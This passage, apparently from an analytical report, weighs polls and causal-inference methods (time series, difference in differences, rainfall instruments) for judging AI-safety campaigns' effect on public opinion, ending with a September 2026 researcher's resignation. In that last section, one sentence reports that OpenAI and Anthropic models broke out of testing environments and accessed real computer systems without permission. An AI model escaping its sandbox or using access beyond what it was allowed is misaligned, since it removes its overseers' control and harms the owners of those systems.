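Except for Pew's, the poll series that go back to 2023 show worry falling and then rising again. It rose by between 6 and 13 points, depending on the question, and most of the rise seems to have happened between early 2025 and early 2026. Quinnipiac and Annenberg found no measurable increase in general pessimism after that. Neither Gallup nor Pew shows Americans more negative overall in 2026 than in 2023, the year most of the campaigns began. A campaign that measures change from 2025 will therefore report a surge that it would not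 find if it measured from 2023.

Surveys show how concerned people are about AI more clearly than how that concern has changed. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Negative views led by 43 points in Pew's survey, 30 in Gallup's and 21 in both Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's. In the fifth, by Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

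The same five surveys also show why answers to different questions can't be combined into a trend. The negative share was 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac), 39% in May (Gallup), 52% in June (Pew) and 39% in June and July (Annenberg). If these figures formed a single series, tens of millions of Americans would have changed their minds three times in four months.

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, not polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one example he gives, 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so its 43% is a less reliable estimate of how many Americans fear extinction than a random sample would give. Changes in YouGov's figures over time are somewhat more reliable, because a bias that stays the same from poll to poll cancels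 out.

### What the growing worry is about

Expectations about jobs changed more than answers to Quinnipiac's general question. The share of Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. In Annenberg's polling, the largest change was in opposition to local data centres.

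Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable focus on these concerns more than ControlAI does. People who fear losing their jobs and those who fear extinction both add to the share who expect AI to do more harm than good, so a rise in that share is weak evidence that warnings about superintelligence are reaching people.

In September 2026, 73% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This single reading is far above YouGov's 43% from June 2025, but "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than "will cause the end of", and Quinnipiac interviewed people soon after a run of public warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

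In March 2026, YouGov asked a question similar to its extinction question, but about technology in general, and found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That result doesn't belong in the series either, since some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

### Why 63% and 64% are not a trend

The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in Pew's February 2026 poll and 64% in AP-NORC's that September. These two polls are not enough to conclude that the seven months of news and campaigning between them changed nothing.

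Pew asked about AI in general, while AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, and only Pew reported a "not sure" share. The polls also used different panels, with 5,119 people in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and 2,140 in the poll that Labow described. Any of these differences could hide a rise or a fall.

YouGov also found in July 2026 that 63% thought AI was moving too fast, while 24% answered "about the right pace". Fox News asked about adoption, and reported that six in ten registered voters thought the *use* of AI was moving too quickly. The agreement between the polls is good evidence that a majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they don't show whether that majority is growing. Pew or AP-NORC would have to repeat its own question to measure that.

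### The party divide

Pew's national figure stayed flat because concern rose by ten points among Democrats over three years and fell by ten among Republicans, who had been the more worried party. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. A year later, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats.

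The gap is wider on fear of extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8 points before weighting, so the 19-point rise is too large to be sampling noise. The one-point fall among conservatives is well within the noise. Conservatives' concern may also have dipped and recovered between the two polls, because concern in the whole population fell by about ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, and conservatives probably contributed to that fall.

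The partisan divide seems to be recent. Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026). They found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans placed AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society, and they described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. Pew's results from June 2025 agree with this, but Pew's seven-point gap had appeared by June 2026.

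Polls from autumn 2026 show larger partisan gaps, though on different questions. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. This 24-point gap in September can't be compared directly with the seven-point gap in June, because Republicans may be more willing to say they are concerned than to call a risk "very serious".

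The most likely explanation is which party holds power. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties had similar views of AI companies in 2024 but very different ones by 2026, after an administration that favours rapid AI development took office. Trust in regulation also fits this explanation. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes that pattern as a reversal. If this explanation is right, some of the growth in liberal worry is opposition to the president's policy, and that part might fade under a Democratic president who favoured the same companies.

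Republicans and Democrats have agreed on some issues. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. In both surveys, the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI was about 22 to 24 points higher among Democrats, but it was a majority in both parties.

For a campaign that wants legislation, the political divide matters as much as the average level of support. Most American laws need some support from both parties in the Senate, so an increase in support that comes almost entirely from liberals may do little to help pass a pause.

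### Britain

British evidence on trends is thinner, and little of it concerns extinction or a pause. The best repeated survey comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. They surveyed about 4,000 people in late 2022 and about 3,500 in late 2024. The share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, a change larger than the margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The first survey took place around the release of ChatGPT, when few people had used such a system. The second ended before ControlAI began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024, so the rise is not evidence of that campaign's effect.

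The British government has also run a tracker survey of public attitudes to data and AI since 2021. It is useful for following trust and familiarity, but it is a poor guide to demand for a ban on superintelligence because it mostly covers how organisations use data and everyday AI.

*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, found mixed evidence on how attitudes were changing and suggested that both the British and American publics might lean towards concern. Later evidence points to growing concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, during a week of public warnings about AI, so the increase it describes may partly reflect that week's news.

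Results from YouGov's British and American questions about extinction can't be combined. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. In the United States, it asks how concerned people are. Someone can think extinction is realistic but too distant to worry about, or unrealistic but still frightening. A gap between the two countries could therefore come entirely from the wording.

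The best-known British figure on prohibition comes from a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, conducted in January 2025 and paid for by ControlAI. TIME reported that 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI chose the subject and had an interest in the answer, but YouGov did the interviewing. The poll can serve as a baseline. If YouGov repeated the question in the same place in the questionnaire, with a sample of the same size, a change of about 4 points would probably be detectable even after allowing for weighting.

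### Worry has risen, but has support for a pause?

Nobody has published a series of polls on pausing AI development comparable to Gallup's on harm or YouGov's on extinction. Our World in Data (2026) described two of YouGov's recurring surveys as among the few sources for studying trends, but those surveys asked about losing jobs to automation and about robots surpassing human intelligence.

YouGov came closest to repeating an American poll question on a pause, but its two polls were less than a month apart. Support fell by eight points between them in April 2023, although both questions mentioned the open letter. Fading publicity for the letter might explain the fall, but such a quick change is also a reason not to read much into any two polls.

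The later polls funded by FLI and Verasight each used different wording. They found between 64% and 69% support for a pause or a prohibition, which is within the range of YouGov's April 2023 results, so support could have risen modestly, stayed the same or fallen modestly.

Questions about regulation are the closest substitute. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. This five-point rise is close to the smallest change that polls of this size can detect, and less than half the 11-point rise in the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Demand for regulation may have risen less because it was already high, leaving fewer people to persuade, or because people can become more worried about their jobs without wanting any particular law.

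YouGov could measure support for a pause directly by repeating the version of its April 2023 question that had no introduction, in which 58% supported a pause. That version would suit a new poll better because it does not rely on a letter that many respondents will have forgotten. With 2,000 people in each poll, support would have to rise to about 62%, or slightly more after weighting, to be distinguishable from the 2023 result.

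## Telling a campaign's effect from the effect of news

Even a perfect series of polls about a pause would not show why opinion had changed. ChatGPT, GPT-4, FLI's pause letter and CAIS's statement on extinction risk all appeared between November 2022 and May 2023. Comparing a poll from before that period with one from after it measures, at best, their combined effect. Researchers have ways of separating causes without an experiment, but each depends on assumptions that are hard to defend for AI campaigns.

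### The jump in concern in 2023

Pew's question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life covers the period well. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) gives the full results:

| Answer | 2021 | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% |

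Concern barely moved between 2021 and December 2022, then rose 14 points in about eight months. Pew interviewed 11,201 people for the last poll, so chance can't explain the rise. But at least five other explanations fit:

- People tried ChatGPT, or saw others use it at work or school, and disliked what it could do.
- GPT-4 convinced them that the technology was improving too quickly.
- The pause letter and the extinction statement persuaded them that experts were worried.
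- Journalists wrote more about AI for their own reasons, including stories about jobs and cheating.
- "AI in daily life" made people think of voice assistants in 2021 and of chatbots in 2023, so the same words described a different technology.

Greater awareness alone does not explain the jump in concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points, to 33%. In December 2022, 31% of those who had heard a lot were concerned, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. If 7% of Americans had moved from the second group to the first and each group's views had stayed the same, national concern would have fallen by about half a point. Instead, concern rose by 16 points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard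 a little.

Dates can sometimes rule out a cause. In Morning Consult's *TechPulse 2023* (2023), 38% of Americans thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives, down from 48% in 2021. The interviews took place on 25–27 April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have contributed to the fall, though the pause letter could have. The fall was 17 points among people with household incomes of at least $100,000 and 10 points among those with less than $50,000. This may be because richer people used chatbots more at work, or because they read more of the newspapers that covered the letter.

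Dividing the 14 points between causes may not make sense. Suppose ChatGPT alone would have raised concern by 8 points, the letter alone by 1 point, and the two together by 14, because reporters took the letter seriously only once their readers had tried a chatbot. The rise would have been 6 points smaller without the letter and 13 points smaller without ChatGPT. These effects add up to 19 points, more than the whole rise. In this example, the campaign can truthfully say that its letter added 6 points, but not that ChatGPT was responsible for only the other 8.

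### Looking for a break in the trend

An interrupted time series compares what happened after an event with what the earlier trend predicted. The usual equation is:

y = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here y is the share of people who are concerned, t is the month, and T is the month of the event. D is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, and b is the monthly trend before the event. The event's effect appears in c, an immediate jump, and d, a change in that trend.

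Suppose monthly polls find concern at 40%, 41% and 42%, then at 48%, 50% and 52% after a campaign launches. Had the old trend continued, concern would have reached 43%, 44% and 45%. At the launch, concern jumped 5 points above that trend, and its monthly growth rose from one point to two. An organiser who compared the average before the launch (41%) with the average after it (50%) would credit the campaign with a 9-point rise, but 3 of those points were expected from the old trend alone.

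The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. Pew's readings are too far apart to test either assumption. They show a nearly flat trend followed by a break of about 13 points, which could have come at any time between December and August. Weekly polls could have separated the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of the pause letter, which came almost four months later. Separating the letter's effect from GPT-4's would have been hard even with weekly polls, because both came out in the same month.

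*The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) used weekly surveys from before and after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Among liberals and people with little racial prejudice, views of the police quickly worsened and more people believed that Black Americans faced discrimination. Conservatives' views changed little or only briefly. The shift was clear, but the protests began within days of the killing, so the timing can't show how much they added to the effect of the killing itself.

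### Comparing places with and without a campaign

A shock that affects the whole country should affect places without a campaign too. Difference in differences uses those places to estimate what would have happened anyway:

effect = (change in campaign areas) − (change in comparison areas)

Suppose concern rises from 40% to 50% in a city where a group campaigns, and from 38% to 45% in a similar city where it does not. The campaign's estimated effect is 10 − 7 = 3 percentage points. The cities can start at different levels, but the method assumes that concern would have risen equally in both without the campaign. That assumption fails if the group chose its city because people there were already becoming worried.

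The comparison also fails if the campaign reaches the second city. If television coverage of a march raises concern there by 2 points, the estimate is still 3 points, but the true effect in the first city is 5. The estimate is also imprecise because it combines the sampling errors of four polls. With 1,000 people in each poll and concern near 40%, the estimate's margin of error is about 6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the group would need about 8,400 people in each poll.

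In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of American protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including gun control, climate change and women's rights. They compared national opinion before and after each wave began, then compared counties that had protests with counties that did not. They combined a database of about 110,000 protests and similar events with tweets, Google searches and surveys, one of which had nearly 500,000 respondents.

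They looked separately at six movements that no particular event had triggered, such as the annual Women's Marches. Organisers had planned these months ahead, so a sudden change in opinion on the day was less likely to have another cause.

Protests sharply increased tweets and searches about the protesters' issues, but both returned to normal within about two weeks. Part of the rise in tweets began some days before the protests, presumably because people were discussing their plans, so a comparison that starts on the day of a march can miss some of its effect. The share of Americans who named the protesters' issue among the country's most important problems also rose, but the increase was close to zero for the six planned movements.

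The protests hardly changed policy views or voting intentions, except for the Black Lives Matter protests that followed Floyd's death. Even that result depended partly on how Gethin and Pons set up the comparison. Size does not explain the exception, since the 2017 Women's March drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on attitudes. Gethin and Pons's revised paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024), added election results and again found minimal effects for most movements. It also found that protests generally caused no backlash unless they became violent.

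These results are discouraging for AI campaigns that hope to persuade the public through marches. Even the smallest movements in the sample drew somewhat fewer than 30,000 recorded participants, while PauseAI UK's march in November 2026 drew 1,000, equivalent to about 5,000 in a country the size of the United States. However, Gethin and Pons measured opinion on familiar subjects such as immigration and guns. A protest might change more minds if many people have not yet formed a view on its subject.

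### Rain and the Tea Party

Places with large protests usually differ from places with small ones, often because people there already agreed with the protesters. An instrumental variable gets around this by using something that changes turnout by chance and has no other connection to the outcome. Rain is a popular choice because it keeps some people at home whatever their neighbours believe. The simplest version of the calculation is:

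effect per protester = (outcome in dry places − outcome in wet places) ÷ (turnout in dry places − turnout in wet places)

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Attendance estimates range from 440,000 to 810,000. Rain fell that day in 588 of the 2,758 counties in the data. Wet and dry counties had voted similarly in earlier elections, and the researchers adjusted for how often each county normally has rain in April.

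Rain reduced the share of people who protested by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republican votes as a share of the population were 1.04 percentage points lower in counties where it rained. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives almost 13 more Republican votes per protester. The full model gives 12.6, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 21.

The rallies also seem to have strengthened the movement. Counties with dry rallies in 2009 had about 13% more local organisers the following year and much larger protests on the rallies' anniversary. In October 2010, strong support for the Tea Party was 6 percentage points higher in dry districts than in rainy ones, and the national average was 12%. Members of Congress from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote out of 24 that year. Because the effects were local and did not fade, Madestam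 and colleagues think the rallies worked mainly by bringing together local people who then kept organising.

To check whether chance could have produced these results, they repeated the analysis using rain on 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, which can't have kept anyone away from a rally in 2009. For the Republican vote, 9.1% of these tests gave an effect at least as large as the original estimate, in either direction. For all the outcomes combined, the figure was 2.9%. The evidence that the rallies mattered is therefore stronger than the evidence for the specific estimate of 12 votes per protester.

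### Can rain affect votes in other ways?

The figure of 12 votes holds only if rain affected the election solely through the number of people at the rallies. Madestam and colleagues note that rain may also have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came and discouraged reporters from covering them. Local newspapers in wet areas published about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, although smaller crowds may have been the reason. If half a point of the 1.04-point difference in votes came through these other routes, the effect of attendance would fall to 0.54 ÷ 0.082, or between six and seven votes per protester.

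Some critics distrust the use of rain to estimate a protest's effect. Mellon (2025), in *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Rain could affect an election through any of these variables, even without a protest. Mellon calculated that many of these links are strong enough to overturn numerous published results. But a link matters only if it applies to the case being studied. Here, rain on one April afternoon would have to affect an election 18 months later by some route other than the protest, which rules out a passing bad mood.

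Rain also covers whole regions, and neighbouring places often share political trends. Simulations in Lind's *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed that this can make standard tests find an effect of rain in up to 99% of cases where none exists. The test with 627 other days handles this problem well, since rain on those days was just as clustered.

The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted the Tea Party results in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017). A reader replied that adjusting for a place's usual rainfall, as Madestam and colleagues had done, removes the worry that wetter places have different politics. In *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), Gaurav Sood objected that there is no settled way to measure rain, so researchers can try several definitions and keep the one that works best. Madestam and colleagues tried several and reported them all. Most results held, but when they used only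 weather stations within 10 miles of a district's centre, the effect on political beliefs was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Michael Dickens reviewed five natural experiments on protest, including the Tea Party study, in *Do Protests Work?* (2025). He was 90% confident that protests work in some situations, but unsure how far this applies to others. Most of the five used rain, so they may share a flaw, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Like most studies of protest, they also cover famous movements, while Gethin and Pons included every large wave in their period and mostly found no effect. Both sets of results can be right, because the Tea Party had a sympathetic party to vote for, an election to vote in and 18 months to organise, whereas Gethin and Pons mainly measured how national opinion changed soon after a protest.

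### Why AI campaigns are harder to study

The Tea Party study used rallies held on a single day in 542 counties, with an average of 815 people in each. PauseAI UK's largest march was only slightly bigger than that average. The nearest equivalent is Irreplaceable's walkout in October 2026, which took place in 50 cities and college campuses. If rain fell on a fifth of them, as in 2009, a researcher would have about ten wet protests to compare with 40 dry ones, and would have turnout figures for few of the 50.

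The crowds are also too small for polls to detect their effect. If each of the 1,000 marchers in London in November 2026 changed the minds of 12 other people, a generous assumption borrowed from the Tea Party, that would be 12,000 people, or about 0.02% of the British population. Two national polls of 1,000 people each can only detect a change of about 4 points or more, which would require more than two million adults to change their minds. An unchanged poll result after a march therefore doesn't show whether the march succeeded or failed on this scale.

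Comparing places is difficult because the campaigns seek national attention. FLI's open letters were available everywhere at once, and people in London and Glasgow can watch the same report about a march. Subtracting one city's change from the other's removes any effect that coverage had on both. County comparisons of American protests have the same limitation, which is why Gethin and Pons also examined national trends.

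Timing is a further obstacle. Organisers sensibly act when people are already paying attention, as PauseAI did when it protested at Bletchley Park around the 2023 summit. But if every protest in a year falls in the same week as a major AI story, that year's data can't separate their effects. Planning some events months ahead, without regard to the news, would help. An annual march on a fixed date, for example, would coincide with a major story only in some years.

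### When worry fills the mailing list

A campaign can grow because public concern is rising, even if the campaign didn't cause the rise. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 adults, 1% of worried people join a campaign's mailing list, whatever the campaign does. If the share of worried people rises from 38% to 52%, as it did nationally in Pew's polls, the list grows from 380 people to 520. The organiser sees the list and public concern rise together and may conclude that her emails are raising concern, although she hasn't persuaded anyone.

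PauseAI UK expects to grow partly this way. The list can still be valuable because the 140 new subscribers might write letters they would not otherwise have written, though that would be an effect on action, not on opinion.

Checking whether public concern or campaign sign-ups rose first helps a little. If concern rises in March and sign-ups rise in April, the sign-ups did not cause the March increase. It is less conclusive if sign-ups rise first, because the keenest people may join in March after a news story that takes until April to worry everybody else. Each can also increase the other, since worried people may join a group whose protests then worry others.

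In the Tea Party data, the simple association between protest turnout and votes was weaker than the estimate based on rain. Reverse causation should have the opposite effect, making protests look more powerful than they are, because sympathetic places produce both large crowds and favourable votes. Madestam and colleagues suggest that errors in crowd counts may be partly responsible, since random errors in measuring a cause make its connection with the outcome look weaker. Poor crowd counts could hide the effects of AI marches in the same way.

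### What a group can set up beforehand

Most of these problems are much easier to reduce before a campaign than after it. An organiser can't go back and ask people what they thought last month, so polling has to start early. Eight monthly polls before a launch and eight after it, with 1,000 people in each, could detect a lasting change of about 1.5 points if opinion had otherwise been flat. If the researcher also has to estimate a trend before and after the launch, the smallest detectable change roughly doubles, to about 3 points. The polls should also include a question on an unrelated subject, such as crime. If answers to that question shift along with answers about AI, the cause is probably not the campaign.

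A group could use a short form to ask new members, "What made you join today?", and offer a news story, a friend, an advertisement, a video and a protest in random order, with space for another answer. It should also ask how worried they were before hearing of the group. If 600 of 1,000 new members mention the news, those 600 can't simply be credited to the news rather than the campaign, because they might have done nothing about their worry if the group had not existed. The answers do show how much recruitment might fall in a month without news. People forget or misjudge what influenced them, so it is best to ask on the day they join.

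Tagged links don't depend on memory, but they usually record only the last step before a visit. Someone who watches a sponsored video on Monday and searches for the group on Thursday will look like a visitor from a search engine. Comparing the tags with people's answers about how they found the group would show how often this happens. Neither method can show whether a person would have joined without the campaign.

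Starting advertisements later in some regions offers a better test of that. Suppose a group begins advertising in half the country's regions in January and in the rest in April, and counts letters to lawmakers per 100,000 residents:

| | December | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that start in January | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Regions that start in April | 11 | 14 | +3 |

National news should affect both sets of regions, so the advertisements' estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 letters per 100,000 residents. The April launch provides a second test: if the estimate is right, letters from the late regions should rise by a similar amount. Letters suit this comparison better than polls because the group can count every letter sent through its own web form instead of relying on a sample. Choosing the early regions at random would make the comparison a randomised experiment and prevent organisers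 from starting where they expect the most support.

A big news story in February could still affect the result, because advertisements may work better when people are already worried. The five letters would then reflect the advertisements' effect in an unusual month. Repeating the test in a quieter period would show how much the news had helped.

Before the first advertisement appears, the group should also publish the start dates, the main outcome and the size of effect it expects. In any given month, at least one measure will probably rise, whether letters, sign-ups, donations, web searches or poll answers. Naming the main outcome in advance prevents the group from choosing whichever one rose.

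## September 2026: a researcher's resignation and the surge that followed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Ten days later, a London newspaper reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK, a group whose largest previous march had drawn about 300. No other news shock since 2023 has such a clear date and such a large apparent response. The response is still hard to interpret because company leaders, politicians and campaigners were all issuing warnings in the same fortnight.

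### The events in order

The background was a pair of announcements in the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The main events of September followed quickly:

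- 3 September: Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announce their bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.
- 8 September, evening in California: Coxon publishes seven posts on the social network X. He writes that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither is acting responsibly.
- 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replies that Coxon is correct and that the company has no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported. Sanders agrees with Coxon and promises to introduce his bill soon.
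- 12 September: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower improvement of AI models.
- 15 September: PauseAI UK protests at Downing Street. On the same day Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, tells a trade union conference that the government needs to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill five days before Coxon's posts, so the posts can't have prompted it, though they probably brought it more attention. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety that week, and the Associated Press presented his appeal as part of a wider alarm, not as a reply to Coxon.

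Amodei's response was unusual for the head of a company under attack. *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei also published a plan to keep building. A reader could therefore take his statement as support for Coxon's factual claims but not for a pause.

Other researchers had left both companies over safety before, but Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss than most. Two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, and Hubinger put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Coxon also gave up his equity by leaving, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, explained that he left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he would not profit if talk of dangerous AI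 raised the company's value. Sceptics often suspect that such talk is marketing. The lost shares are good evidence against that motive in Coxon's case, but they are not evidence for or against his forecast.

### Why 169 million views are not 169 million people

The Associated Press reported that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". By 13 September, paddo put the total at 169 million views. Both figures appear to come from X's view counter, which counts how often posts appear on screens, so the number of people reached must be smaller.

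X counts a view whether someone scrolls past a post or reads every word. Coxon's warning ran to seven posts, so if the total covers all of them, one person who read to the end added at least seven views. If the posts appeared on the average viewer's screen five times, the 169 million views would represent about 34 million people. If half of those people scrolled past, about 17 million read anything. The true average might be two or ten, and the estimates for those two averages differ by a factor of five.

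Comparing two posts on the same platform is safer, because the view counter has similar faults for both. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's post about his resignation from OpenAI, which implies about six million views for Leike's post. X may have changed how it ranks and displays posts between the two, but that change would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap.

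At least 59% of the 169 million views came by the morning of 10 September, less than two days after the first post. The total excludes people who learned of the warning elsewhere. Coxon had a Wikipedia article by 9 September and began giving interviews almost immediately. In *The AI Tipping Point*, published in TIME, Perrigo (2026) credited Coxon's resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety.

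### What "tens of thousands" of sign-ups could mean

Foot reported PauseAI UK's surge on 18 September but gave no exact count. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, and "signed up to the campaign" could mean joining a mailing list, registering as a member or signing a statement. The figure probably came from the group, whose director, Joseph Miller, gave Foot an interview.

Even the lowest reading is far above PauseAI UK's normal growth. A quantity that doubles every seven months, as the group once claimed for its protests, grows by about 2.3% a week:

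weekly growth = 2^(7 ÷ 213) − 1 ≈ 0.023

Here 213 is the number of days in seven months. If PauseAI UK had started September with 50,000 people on its list, as many as ControlAI had on its British list and surely more than PauseAI UK really had, a normal week would have added about 1,150. Twenty thousand sign-ups would be more than 17 times that. Ordinary growth explains very little of the surge, whatever the exact figure.

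Foot linked the sign-ups to both the stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of extinction. Miller's account suggests the warnings mattered more. He described three years of fairly steady growth and then a complete change "last week", the week of Coxon's posts. The companies had already disclosed the break-ins during the summer. The break-ins may still have contributed, since they gave people a recent example of AI systems escaping control.

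One British group's figure is not enough to judge how the whole movement fared. ControlAI and PauseAI US recruit separately, and their audiences differ in size. Twenty thousand newcomers would add 10% to ControlAI's mailing list of 200,000, but would be ten times the number of accounts on PauseAI's chat server. A fair comparison would require daily sign-up counts from each group, starting in August, with people who joined several groups counted once. Splitting the totals by country would also help, because Coxon's posts were in English and the American and British press covered them heavily.

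The number of people who stayed involved matters more than the number who signed up. PauseAI UK's London march in November drew about 1,000 people. If all of them had joined in September, they would be 5% of 20,000 sign-ups, or about 1% of 90,000. These percentages understate how many remained interested, since someone in Leeds who reads every email and writes to their MP may never travel to a march. They also overstate the share of September sign-ups who marched, because some of the 1,000 had been supporters for years.

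A better measure is the share of September's recruits who took some action within 90 days of joining. For people who joined in the first week, that period ends in early December 2026. PauseAI UK could compare them with people who joined in July. If 40% of July's recruits and 10% of September's took action within 90 days, the surge would have brought in many people with a passing interest. But 10% of 20,000 is 2,000 people, which would still be a large number for a chapter that had about 100 fairly reliable participants earlier in the year.

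### Polls before and after the posts

Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described a Politico poll from the weeks after Coxon's resignation in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published two days earlier and apparently covering the same poll, reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. Without earlier answers to the same question, neither report is evidence that worry rose.

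| Poll | Timing | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain | December 2025 | Whether people are concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | 75% concerned, including 29% very concerned |
| Quinnipiac, United States | March and September 2026 | Whether AI will do more harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% more harm in March, 53% in September |
| Quinnipiac, United States | September 2026 | Whether people are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
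| Politico, United States | Reported on 16–18 September 2026 | Whether AI could destroy humanity | Most see a risk |
| YouGov, United States | 18–21 September 2026 | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |

Only Quinnipiac's question about daily life was asked both before and after 8 September, and the share expecting more harm did not rise. This is some evidence against the idea that September turned the public against AI. However, the two polls were six months apart, so pessimism could have fallen over the summer and risen again in September. People can also become frightened of superintelligence without changing their view of chatbots at work.

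A YouGov poll, public by 15 September, found that 61% of American liberals were concerned about human extinction, up 19 points from 2023. The rise could have come at any time in those three years, so the poll doesn't show that the resignation caused it. If the interviews took place before the evening of 8 September, the posts contributed nothing to the rise.

The closest British polls used different questions. In December 2025, YouGov interviewed 1,287 adults about whether AI could eventually threaten humanity. On 10 September 2026, it asked whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". A threat to humanity could mean mass unemployment or war, and "eventually" sets no time limit, so people could be concerned in December and still answer "unrealistic" in September without changing their minds. The September poll was very well timed, since most Britons would not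 have heard about the posts before 9 September. It would have measured the shock much better if YouGov had also asked the same question a month earlier.

December's question is also limited because 75% of respondents were already concerned, which left little room for that share to rise. A frightening week would mostly move people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned. If YouGov repeated the question with a sample of the same size, the "very concerned" share would have to rise from 29% to about 33% or 34% for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

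British worry about AI was also growing before September. YouGov reported after the week's warnings that Britons were increasingly worried about AI's impact, but King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) had already found in May that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. By July, Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reported that a growing share of adults thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Any estimate of September's effect has to subtract this earlier rise, much of which was about jobs.

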